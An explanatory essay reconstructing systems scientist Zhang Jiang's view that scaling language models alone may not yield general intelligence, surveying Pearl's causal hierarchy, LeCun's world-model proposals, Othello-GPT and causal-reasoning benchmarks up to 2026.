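# Zhang Jiang on paths to general intelligence: causality, world models and complex systems

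## Who Zhang Jiang is and what he argues about general intelligence

Zhang Jiang (张江, "Jiang Zhang" on his English papers) is a Chinese systems scientist who works on complex systems and artificial intelligence. He is a professor in the School of Systems Science at Beijing Normal University and the founder of Swarma Club (集智俱乐部), a Chinese community for people who study both subjects. A complex system has many interacting parts, such as a living cell, a city or an online forum. Zhang's main research subject is causal emergence, which occurs when a summary description of such a system carries more causal information than a detailed one.

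Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether bigger versions of the same kind of model will reach general intelligence. Zhang's teaching and papers suggest that size alone will not be enough, because general intelligence also needs causal reasoning, a model of how the world responds to actions, and descriptions of the world at several scales. This argument is a reconstruction. Zhang taught or signed some parts, students and colleagues supplied others, and the conclusion about size is an inference from the rest.

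### From complex systems to AI

Swarma Club (集智俱乐部) dates from 2003 and is best known for its reading groups, in which members meet weekly, now mostly online, to work through papers on one theme. The groups began in 2008 and had covered more than 50 themes by July 2025, according to a club announcement that month. A 2013 group on deep learning led to a weather app, Caiyun, and a causal science group that began in 2020 grew into what the club calls the largest causal science community in China. Zhang also founded Swarma Campus (集智学园), a company that grew out of the club in 2016 and sells courses, and he chairs the non-profit centre that runs the club. He has advised research institutes at Tencent and Huawei.

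Zhang came to AI through modelling. His *Publications* page lists work on the growth of cities and firms, on flows of attention through websites, and on what he calls the automated modelling of complex systems. In automated modelling, a neural network learns a system's dynamics from records of its behaviour over time, so the researcher doesn't have to write the equations by hand. The network also learns any connections between the system's parts that nobody could observe directly. Causal emergence raises the further question of what level of detail such a model should use to describe the system.

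### Prediction, scaling, emergence and general intelligence

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT learns by next-token prediction. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token more likely. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the average loss

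L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the sum. If the probability was one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation without changing this basic method. Shu, Li and colleagues note in *Large Language Models*, a review from Fudan University, that a model's perplexity falls predictably as its parameters and training data grow. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Scaling looked so promising because lower perplexity usually goes with better results on language tasks. But perplexity measures prediction, so its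 predictable fall doesn't establish how much other abilities improve with scale.

The word "scaling" appears in Zhang's publications in a sense unrelated to making language models larger. His 2023 book *规模法则* ("Scaling Laws") is about power laws in nature and society, formulas that relate the size of an organism, a city or a company to its other large-scale properties. His long interest in these laws has no bearing on whether larger language models will become generally intelligent.

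Developers train the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 first on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers or finished tasks. An argument against next-token prediction alone therefore does not automatically apply to these models.

"General intelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means the ability to handle nearly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. A program that can only play Go does not have it. Chinese authors write 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) or 强人工智能 (strong AI), which mean roughly the same thing in this debate.

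Emergence is the concept closest to Zhang's own research. Swarma Club's 2021 announcement *因果涌现读书会启动* ("The causal emergence reading group begins") defines it as the properties or laws that a complex system shows at the large scale and that cannot be reduced to the small scale. The club's example is an insect, whose molecules collide without purpose even though the insect moves as if it were in charge of them. People discussing language models often use "emergence" more loosely, to mean an ability that small models lack and larger ones show.

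### Zhang's lectures and courses, 2021–2025

Zhang gave that reading group's opening lecture, "Emergence, causality, self-reference", online on 14 August 2021. According to the abstract, researchers usually model a complex system at one scale, but the most puzzling phenomena appear in the passage between scales. Crossing levels is therefore "a necessary step" for understanding emergence or causality in depth. The lecture would also, according to the abstract, explain why machine learning combined with the theory of causal emergence might solve the riddles of life and consciousness.

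To move from a small scale to a large one, a researcher needs a coarse-graining, which maps many detailed states to fewer summary states. A badly designed coarse-graining destroys the property the researcher hoped to find. According to the club's announcement, deep learning made a general-purpose method possible. So in 2021 Zhang treated neural networks as a tool for studying complex systems, and the lecture abstract makes no claim about what a neural network would need to be intelligent.

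He returned to the subject in a talk, "Causal emergence identification in complex systems", at a closed workshop on 27 March (the programme on Swarma Club's *Causal Emergence Community* site doesn't give the year). The other speakers included Erik Hoel, the American neuroscientist who developed the theory of causal emergence. Zhang also edited a special issue of the journal *Entropy* on causality and complex systems with Peng Cui of Tsinghua University and the complexity researcher Hector Zenil. Its topics include areas of AI such as causal representation learning (finding the variables that matter causally in raw data) and causal reinforcement learning.

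The most useful document for understanding his view of AI is the outline of a twelve-lesson course he taught on Swarma Campus from March to June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Lesson eight goes from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to ChatGPT. Lesson ten is on complex systems and covers learning causal laws, "a complete closed loop that includes decision and feedback", and reinforcement learning with a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment will change. Lesson eleven is on causal machine learning and begins with the difference between causation and correlation. Lesson twelve returns to world models and connects causality to reinforcement learning.

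The outline shows that by the spring of 2023 Zhang taught causality and world models as subjects in their own right, which a student would not pick up from the lesson on ChatGPT. It does not support reading the sequence as an argument that starts with language models and then covers everything they lack. It also includes lessons on image recognition and on networks for graph data, and its introduction describes the whole field favourably, saying that AI was solving one hard problem after another, from human language to the structure of proteins.

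Later that year he co-wrote *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and Lyu, 2023), a survey of his specialty. It divides the links between causal emergence (CE) and AI into two kinds of problem, "CE with machine learning" and "CE for machine learning". The second kind matters here because the theory could improve learning systems as well as use them.

In July 2025 Zhang and three colleagues from other universities started a reading group on simulating societies with language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what each simulated person does. The club's announcement credits these agents with human-like reasoning and decision-making, and even with memory, learning and personality. It is promotional text for a group with four initiators, so it may not reflect Zhang's considered judgement. Still, he would have had little reason to help start the group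 if he thought language models could do nothing beyond surface statistics.

In 2021 Zhang used neural networks to find large-scale patterns, and by 2025 he was using language models as the agents in the simulated system. None of these lectures, courses or announcements, from before or after ChatGPT, includes his view on whether scaling leads to general intelligence. They therefore don't show whether ChatGPT changed his mind. The latest is from July 2025, so it also predates the models of 2026.

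### The five premises

The case for the view associated with Zhang runs as follows, with the best available support for each step.

1. Next-token prediction learns associations. An association is a pattern of what tends to go with what, and the loss formula above asks for nothing more: the probability of the next token, given the earlier ones. The bluntest statement of this comes from the club. In the text for its reading group on causal inference, Swarma Club wrote that most current AI systems "are only curve fitting" and traced three weaknesses to that fact: they adapt poorly to new conditions, people cannot explain their outputs, and they do not understand cause and effect. The text follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl closely. Zhang's own contribution is the 2023 lesson that separates causation from correlation, and its application to language models is an inference.

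2. General intelligence needs answers about interventions and counterfactuals. A doctor wants to know what will happen if she gives the drug (an intervention) and whether this patient would have recovered without it (a counterfactual). Pearl put these questions on the upper two levels of a three-level hierarchy and, as the China Computer Federation (CCF) summarises him, held that machine learning had reached only the lowest, which he considered weak AI. Swarma Club agreed that joining causal inference to machine learning is a key step towards strong AI. Pearl's book *Causality* is among the recommended books for Zhang's 2023 course. That suggests he takes the theory seriously, which is some way short of saying that no system can be generally intelligent without it. Other Chinese scholars think events have overtaken Pearl: Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*,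 argue that models such as GPT-4 refuted his criticism of AI, though they still see value in giving an agent a dedicated engine for causal inference.

3. General intelligence needs a model of what actions do. Here Zhang's teaching is a better guide, because the closed loop of decision and feedback in his tenth lesson is just the setting in which such a model earns its keep. The explicit link to general intelligence comes from a 2024 reading group led by Mou Muyun, a doctoral student in Zhang's school, and the engineer Zhang Dexiang. Their announcement, published by Swarma Club, asks whether large language models can lead to general intelligence and cites Yann LeCun's opinion that they are a simplified special case of a world model, without variables for actions. It leaves the question open. Slides from the Fudan NLP Lab present world models, together with robots and other embodied systems,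 as the next goal for large language models. On that picture a world model extends the language model and need not replace it.

4. That model must work at several scales. Someone who plans a journey thinks about cities and trains, and about individual footsteps only when there are stairs. Of the three requirements for general intelligence, this one has the firmest root in Zhang's work, in the 2021 claim that crossing levels is a necessary step. But that claim was about scientists who study complex systems. To get from there to intelligence, one has to add that an agent acting in a complex world faces the same problem as the scientist. Mou took that step in a talk on 12 May 2024: in the abstract that Swarma Club published, an agent in a complex environment "often" needs a world model with several scales, in time and space and in both states and actions. The word "often" makes this weaker than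 a requirement. Yang Mingzhe, then a master's student in the same school, spoke on causal emergence for AI in another of the club's groups, "AI by Complexity"; Zhang was not among the six initiators whom Swarma Club listed.

5. So scaling alone is not enough. This is an inference from the other four, and Zhang might well qualify it.

The inference also has a gap, because the first premise describes what a model is trained to do, while the conclusion concerns what the model learns, and these can differ. Text is full of reports of experiments, plans that went wrong, and summaries of complicated events. A model might predict such text most efficiently by representing causes, actions and scales internally. The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025) makes a version of this argument in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What exactly did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?"). Using sentences that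 contain the noun "table" and the adjective "hungry", he argues that training text contains enough information about how people deal with objects and sensations for a model to reconstruct an approximate world model. He compares the language model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know things only by their shadows. He thinks the shadows are enough for language models to lead to general intelligence, even if language is only a tool for communication and plays no part in thought.

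A defender of the fifth premise therefore has to show that training on prediction does not produce these abilities, or produces them too unreliably to count. This requires testing how trained models respond to questions about interventions, the results of their own actions, and systems at more than one scale, because the design of the training objective cannot show it.

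## Causal reasoning: Pearl's hierarchy and the limits of prediction

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) gives each of the three levels in his hierarchy its own kind of formula.

- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among the cases in which someone observes x. Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and sales records alone are enough to establish that.
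- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside. A shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price can't read the answer off its sales records. Earlier price rises had causes of their own, such as a shortage, which may also have affected sales.
- A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Pearl's example is Joe, who left college after two years: what would he earn if he had finished?

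Association, intervention and counterfactual each have a precise meaning in a structural causal model. Such a model has a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes. It also has background variables, which represent everything outside the model, and a probability for each of their values. To compute an association, one runs the rules as they stand. To compute the effect of an intervention, one replaces the rule for X with the constant x and runs the rest. To compute a counterfactual, one first works out which background values fit what actually happened, then sets X to x and reruns the other rules with those values.

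### Why a lower level does not settle a higher one

Suppose X is a fair coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and Y copies it. Now suppose instead that a hidden fair coin Z sets both X and Y. In both cases, half the rounds read 0 and 0, half read 1 and 1, and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1, so we couldn't distinguish the cases however many rounds we recorded. But if someone places X heads up by hand, Y follows X in the first case, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1. In the second case, Y still follows Z, so the probability is 0.5.

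Experiments can't answer every counterfactual question either. Let X be a fair coin again, and let U be a second, independent fair coin. Suppose Y equals either U or X xor U, which is 1 exactly when X and U differ. In both cases Y is 1 half the time, whatever value an experimenter gives X. Now suppose one round gives X = 1 and Y = 0. If Y = U, then U was 0, and Y would still have been 0 had X been 0. If Y = X xor U, then U was 1, and Y would have been 1 had X been 0. If X is a treatment and Y is survival, the trial results therefore can't show whether a treated patient who died would have survived without the treatment.

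Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example in which different levels of the hierarchy lead to opposite conclusions. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and in 95% of them. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks very effective. But only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died.

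### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the rule. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one level do not determine all the facts at the level above. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, but there are some between intervention and counterfactual, including the copying coin. Once experiments establish that Y always equals X, they also determine what Y would have been had X been different.

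The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, finitely many values and no causal loops. It applies to someone who has lower-level data and nothing else. More data or computing power would not help that person, but an assumption about what causes what often does, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. In the drug example, an analyst who knows that doctors went by blood pressure can look at each blood-pressure group separately and then average over the population. The formula is

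P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z stands for blood pressure. Among treated patients, everyone with high blood pressure survives, and so do 1.64% of the others. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so the formula gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. That is the right answer, and it took no experiment. It did take knowledge of the causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly affect which.

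The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the line between the upper two levels is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already involves a counterfactual. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses the objection and notes that a causal graph and observational data can be enough to work out the probabilities at the level of intervention, while other counterfactuals usually require the exact causal rules. Whether or not Maudlin is right, the dispute about language models starts at the lower step, from association to intervention.

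### How Zhang uses the hierarchy

*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on causal emergence with Zhang as the last of six authors, adopts Pearl's view of prediction. It states that prediction-based learning "is situated at the level of association" and cannot deal with interventions and counterfactuals. This is better evidence for the first premise than the lesson titles of Zhang's 2023 course, because it is an explicit claim in a paper he co-authored.

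The claim is about the automated modelling of complex systems, such as flocks of birds and epidemics, and it rests on a different worry from the hidden coin. Yang and colleagues assume that the records leave out no variables. If so, seeing the system in a given state and putting it in that state lead to the same future, and a perfect predictor would correctly predict the effects of interventions wherever it had enough data. But a network that learns from the states a system usually visits may fail in states it rarely visits. NIS+, the method in the paper, counters this by weighting the data as if someone had set the large-scale states uniformly at random.

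Ordinary text omits a great deal, so a language model's training data do not meet the paper's assumption. Applying Zhang's sentence to language models therefore requires a further argument.

### From the theorem to language models

Pearl wrote that a system stays at the first level of his hierarchy, whatever its training objective, if it optimises some property of the observed data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". Next-token prediction seems to fit that description.

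But text can state causal relations directly. A table of altitudes and temperatures contains only an association, and a statistician has to work out what causes what, while an encyclopedia states that higher altitude makes the air colder. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole in the theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem requires may already be in the training data. Its example is the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, for which national wealth is a likely common cause. A text that describes this causal graph is just one more observation for a model trained on it, yet it is enough to work out the effect of an intervention, namely that making people eat chocolate would not produce more laureates.

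Zečević and colleagues conjecture from this that a language model gets a causal question right only when the answer was in its training data and reciting it minimises the training error, which would make the model a "causal parrot". They concede that much of this is nearly impossible to check, and their own experiments gave it mixed support. One set of twenty questions used chains of up to ten letters, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right, and 100% once the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 got 100% without them. The letters stand for nothing in particular, so a model that only recited facts should have failed. Zečević and colleagues suspect that their questions were in GPT-4's training data; if they were not, the conjecture is too strong.

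Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Stanford replied more directly to Pearl in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They distinguish passive data from observational data. Someone who reads about an experiment learns passively, but still learns from the results of an intervention. They trained a network to imitate an expert in a simulated world of five variables whose causal links changed every round. The expert first set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in training, but was a main influence on it in the test. The network, now running its own experiments, discovered this and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlation.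 It could do this only by intervening during the test.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. In a text game, the model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four solved examples, but the feature that mattered in the test never decided the reward in them. Chinchilla could solve the new case only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

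So a model trained on prediction is not, in principle, limited to association. It is less clear how far this result generalizes, because the simulated worlds had few variables and no causal loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models would develop more robust strategies if they also trained by acting.

Current models get some training through intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention because the learner acts and observes the result. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns a test learns about the program in the same way. It gets no such evidence about drugs or interest rates, where it still depends on what people have written.

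### Tests of causal reasoning, 2023–2026

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 questions, became the standard test of Pearl's three levels. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes, a program takes a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, picks a query, computes the answer and turns everything into English with a template. Models at the time scored slightly above chance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the graph and the numbers. CLadder therefore tests calculation and does not show whether a model can tell which graph fits a real situation.

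Reasoning models now regularly score above 90% on CLadder, so *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is out of date in describing frontier models as plateauing well short of that on interventions and counterfactuals. The paper also attributes the recent gains to better pattern completion over causal-sounding text, a suspicion that has held up better.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the text. It answered 87% correctly. Many questions about average effects can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, which formal causal reasoning needs, the accuracy of five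 frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test from 2025. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) reports that language models in general scored close to random on CounterBench.

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder data in training and learned its shortcuts, but they can't confirm this without access to the training data. A model might also arrive at the comparison without having seen the data, since it is the natural guess when nobody mentions a common cause. Either way, a high CLadder score is poor evidence that a model reasoned from the graph.

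*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports another kind of shortcut. Of the intervention and counterfactual questions its generator first produced, 57.9% could be answered with a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy. The finished benchmark filters the questions to reduce that share. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, averaged 46.1% on the benchmark across 18 question types, with scores between 31% and 68%.

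*InterveneBench* (2026) is closer to research practice and tests whether models can choose a study design for questions about real social systems. Without extra help, GPT-5.1 chose the reference method in 57% of the 42 cases that called for difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. It chose the reference method in 40% of the 15 cases that called for an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. More than one design can be reasonable, and GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so these scores are weak evidence of current models' limits.

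Agents gave the best result so far. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave each agent a newly generated story, a table of data and a sandbox for writing code. In one story, a subsidy leads farmers to irrigate and irrigation erodes the soil, while an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion, much like the hidden coin. The graph and data cannot settle some questions, and on those the agent scores only if it declines to answer. On the tasks marked right or wrong, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% on average over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.7% and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 72.8%.

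The stories, graphs and data were all new, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result. But each run had only about 34 such tasks, and the pass rate combines the three levels, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra handles counterfactuals in particular. GPT-6 Astra had no clear lead on numerical estimates, with a median error of 0.084 on the benchmark's scale against 0.080 for GLM 5.3. The agents could also run code, so the tasks didn't test next-token prediction alone.

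### Wu and Yu on what survives of Pearl's programme

Wu and Yu had declared Pearl's criticism of AI refuted, based on much earlier evidence. They cite GPT-4 scores of 97% at telling which of two variables causes the other, 92% on counterfactual questions and 86% at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in a described situation. Their explanation resembles the loophole in *Causal Parrots*. They say that Pearl was arguing against statisticians who work from data alone, and that he overlooked reasoning from knowledge, which text already contains. They also say he admitted in a September 2023 interview that he had been wrong.

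If the scores are sound, they refute only the prediction that a system without a causal inference engine cannot answer questions above the first level. Wu and Yu still regard what happens inside the model as curve fitting and doubt that it amounts to understanding. They also allow for the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract form of pattern recognition.

In their view, structural causal models remain valuable because anyone who needs a reliable answer still has to build a model and collect data. The hardest part is drawing the causal graph, which takes expert knowledge and better data than social scientists usually have. Wu and Yu suggest that language models could propose candidate graphs and criticise the ones people draw. The benchmarks also still use Pearl's mathematics. CLadder and CausalDS compute their correct answers from structural causal models,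 and Clarke and colleagues could expose the shortcuts in CLadder because the theory specifies what information each question needs.

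## World models: LeCun's proposal, Zhang's position and what language models learn

Besides knowing what causes what, an agent needs to know how its situation will change if it does one thing rather than another, and a world model predicts this. The model has two parts. An encoder turns what the agent observes and remembers into a state s, a compact description of how things stand. A transition rule,

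p(s′ | s, a),

gives the probability of each next state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for anything that represents the world or predicts what comes next. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) of Tsinghua University put that ambiguity into the title of their survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* For planning, the action a is essential.

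Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital reaches a junction. It goes through one planning cycle:

1. Encode. The robot turns its camera images and its map into a state: where it is, what it carries and where it has to go.
2. Predict. The left corridor takes 5 minutes, but there is a 20% chance of a locked door, which would make it 20. The right corridor always takes 9.
3. Score. The left corridor takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, against 9 for the right.
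4. Choose. The robot goes left, looks again and repeats the cycle.

The robot's plan depends on an accurate transition rule. If the true chance of a locked door were 30%, the left corridor would average 9.5 minutes and the robot would have chosen badly.

### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, designed a whole agent around this cycle in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the state, an actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores them. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task.

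In a talk in Beijing in June 2023, LeCun described two ways to run the agent. In the first, it goes straight from perception to action without using the world model, as people do when they act out of habit. In the second, it uses the world model to predict the cost of a sequence of actions, and keeps adjusting the actions to lower that cost. It makes these adjustments using gradients, which are also used to train neural networks, but here they change the actions, not the network's parameters.

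LeCun would put safety rules in the fixed part of the cost module, and he told the audience that this guarantees the agent will satisfy them. That claim seems too strong, because the agent applies the rules to predicted states. If the world model is wrong, the agent can break a rule while predicting that it won't.

The most distinctive part of the design is what the world model predicts. LeCun's group tried to predict video frames in 2016 and got blurry pictures, because the network averaged over all the things that might happen next. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the future and ignores the pixels. One encoder turns the present x into a representation s_x, and another turns the future y into s_y. Training then reduces

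D(s_y, Pred(s_x, a, z)),

where D measures the difference between the real and the predicted representation. The variable z covers whatever the present leaves open, such as which way the car ahead will turn.

The encoders can discard unpredictable details, like the movement of leaves, but they can also discard everything. If both output the same numbers whatever the input, the prediction is perfect but useless. To prevent this collapse, training also pushes s_x and s_y to carry as much information as possible and z to carry as little as possible, according to slides from a lecture LeCun gave at Harvard in March 2024.

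The hierarchical version stacks several such predictors. For a trip from New York to Beijing, the top level's plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, whose plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi, and so on down to muscle movements. In 2023 LeCun said nobody had built this or shown that it could work. His 2024 slides list a hierarchical JEPA for toy planning problems as work in progress.

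The single-level version works on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained an action-conditioned version on less than 62 hours of robot video. This version controlled robot arms that picked up and put down objects in two labs that were not in the training data. It planned by comparing predicted representations with a picture of the goal. For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, which the hierarchy is supposed to plan.

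### The argument that errors compound

LeCun thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, and his best-known argument concerns how they write. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and suppose these errors are independent. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that the only remedy within this kind of model is to make the error rate as small as possible, and that researchers should therefore redesign the system.

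The arithmetic is right, but real errors aren't independent. A model might get 10% of tokens wrong on one question in ten, because it misunderstands the subject, and make no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token answers would be correct.

A model can also write a wrong line and then fix it. If the repaired answer counts as correct, the error never took it outside LeCun's set of correct answers, so e covers only the errors that the model fails to repair. The formula still holds, but there is no reason to think that e is near 1%. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens and repairs 99% of those errors, e is 0.01%, and a 100-token answer is correct 99% of the time. Outside checks also help. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being correct, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of including a correct one, which a program's tests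 or a proof checker can identify.

LeCun's own agent has the same problem, because it feeds each predicted state back into the world model to predict the next one. It handles this by planning in a few large steps and observing its surroundings again after it acts. A language model does much the same thing when it writes an outline first and runs its code as it goes.

He gave two further arguments. The first is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation between input and output. That is true for each token, but a reasoning model can write thousands of extra tokens before it answers. Yuan Yulin reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

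The other argument is about data. In his Harvard slides, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the size of a large language model's training text. But JEPA is based on the idea that most visual detail is irrelevant, so counting raw bytes surely exaggerates the gap.

### Where Zhang agrees with LeCun and where he differs

Zhang has no known published statement about LeCun's proposal. The best evidence of his position is the 2023 survey by Yuan and colleagues, to which he contributed equally with the first author.

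The survey and LeCun agree that standard machine learning lacks something essential. LeCun emphasises planning and experience of the physical world, while Yuan and colleagues write that conventional machine learning "can only capture the information or associations within the data" and want new methods that take causality into account. Both want a network to compress raw observations into a summary and then learn how the summary changes. Swarma Club's Chinese introduction to the survey, which Zhang reviewed, also says the two architectures have something in common. The survey connects the search for causal emergence with reinforcement learning that uses a world model, and suggests that an agent able to learn causal emergence may be able to act with a purpose.

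The differences are easiest to see in the Neural Information Squeezer (NIS), the network Zhang's group uses to look for causal emergence. NIS turns a detailed state x into a summary y and learns a rule that predicts the next y from the current one, with no input for actions. Yuan and colleagues call NIS a "machine observer", which is fair because it can predict how a flock of birds will move, but not what would happen if someone scared the birds. It would need an action variable to be a world model in the sense defined above.

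NIS also has to turn its predicted summary back into a prediction of the detailed state, with an error below a set limit. This rules out a summary that contains no information about the state, the same collapse that JEPA has to avoid. LeCun avoids it by other means, since he thinks predicting every detail is the wrong goal.

They also differ on reinforcement learning. In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning it in favour of planning, except to correct the world model or the cost estimate when a plan goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues think their ideas fit naturally into reinforcement learning, and Zhang taught it together with world models in his 2023 course. The difference may be small in practice, because LeCun cites Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents that learn a world model, as similar to his own planner.

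The contrast is greater on language models. LeCun states flatly in his slides that scaling them up will not produce human-level AI. The survey contains no such forecast in its discussion of machine learning. It lists the sudden appearance of abilities in large language models and the origin of the first living cell as examples of emergence that need an explanation, and proposes to look for "the hidden causation within large models". That phrase refers to causal links between artificial neurons, so it doesn't mean that Zhang thinks these models understand causes in the world. But he does seem to find them interesting as complex systems, whether or not he sees them as a route to general intelligence.

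Mou Muyun's Swarma Club sessions in 2024 came closer to LeCun's subject. The notices for the March and May sessions both identify Mou as a member of Zhang's research group, so the sessions are evidence of what the group studies, but not of Zhang's own opinion of LeCun.

### Whether prediction already produces world models

LeCun wants to build a world model into the agent. That would be unnecessary if next-token prediction already produced one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it, a view Yuan Yulin partly shares.

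The classic experiment is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. A second network, trained to read the position of the discs from the first one's internal activity, got less than 2% of squares wrong. When the researchers changed that activity as if a disc had switched colour, the predicted moves usually changed to fit the new board. So the first network had learned a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. The result is important, but Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a model can be trained on millions of games.

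Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a model can predict well without having learned an accurate map. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the models' next turns were nearly always legal. The researchers checked whether the models treated two routes to the same junction alike and distinguished routes to different junctions. The models often failed these tests, and a street map reconstructed from their output had impossible roads that crossed over others. In one model, unexpected detours on 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random routes handled detours much better, which suggests that the choice of training data was part of the problem.

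In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted future positions very accurately but hadn't learned the mechanics behind them. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

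A more direct test of the transition rule gave mixed results. Yuan Yulin reports a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted how everyday actions, such as boiling water, change the state of a text game. It was right about 60% of the time. LeCun took this as support for his view, while a critic replied that 60% without special training already made GPT-4 something of a world model. Both have a point, but 60% accuracy isn't enough for planning. If errors were independent and couldn't be corrected, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row would be about 0.6%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, however.

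These experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a world model or a set of shortcuts that looks like one, depending on the data and the task. So neither Sutskever's argument nor LeCun's settles the question in general.

### Why capable agents must have a world model

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind consider an agent that must make good decisions after many different interventions on its environment. They prove that an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from enough of these decisions, and that the model is more accurate when the decisions are better. The agent must therefore have learned the information in this model, whatever its method of learning.

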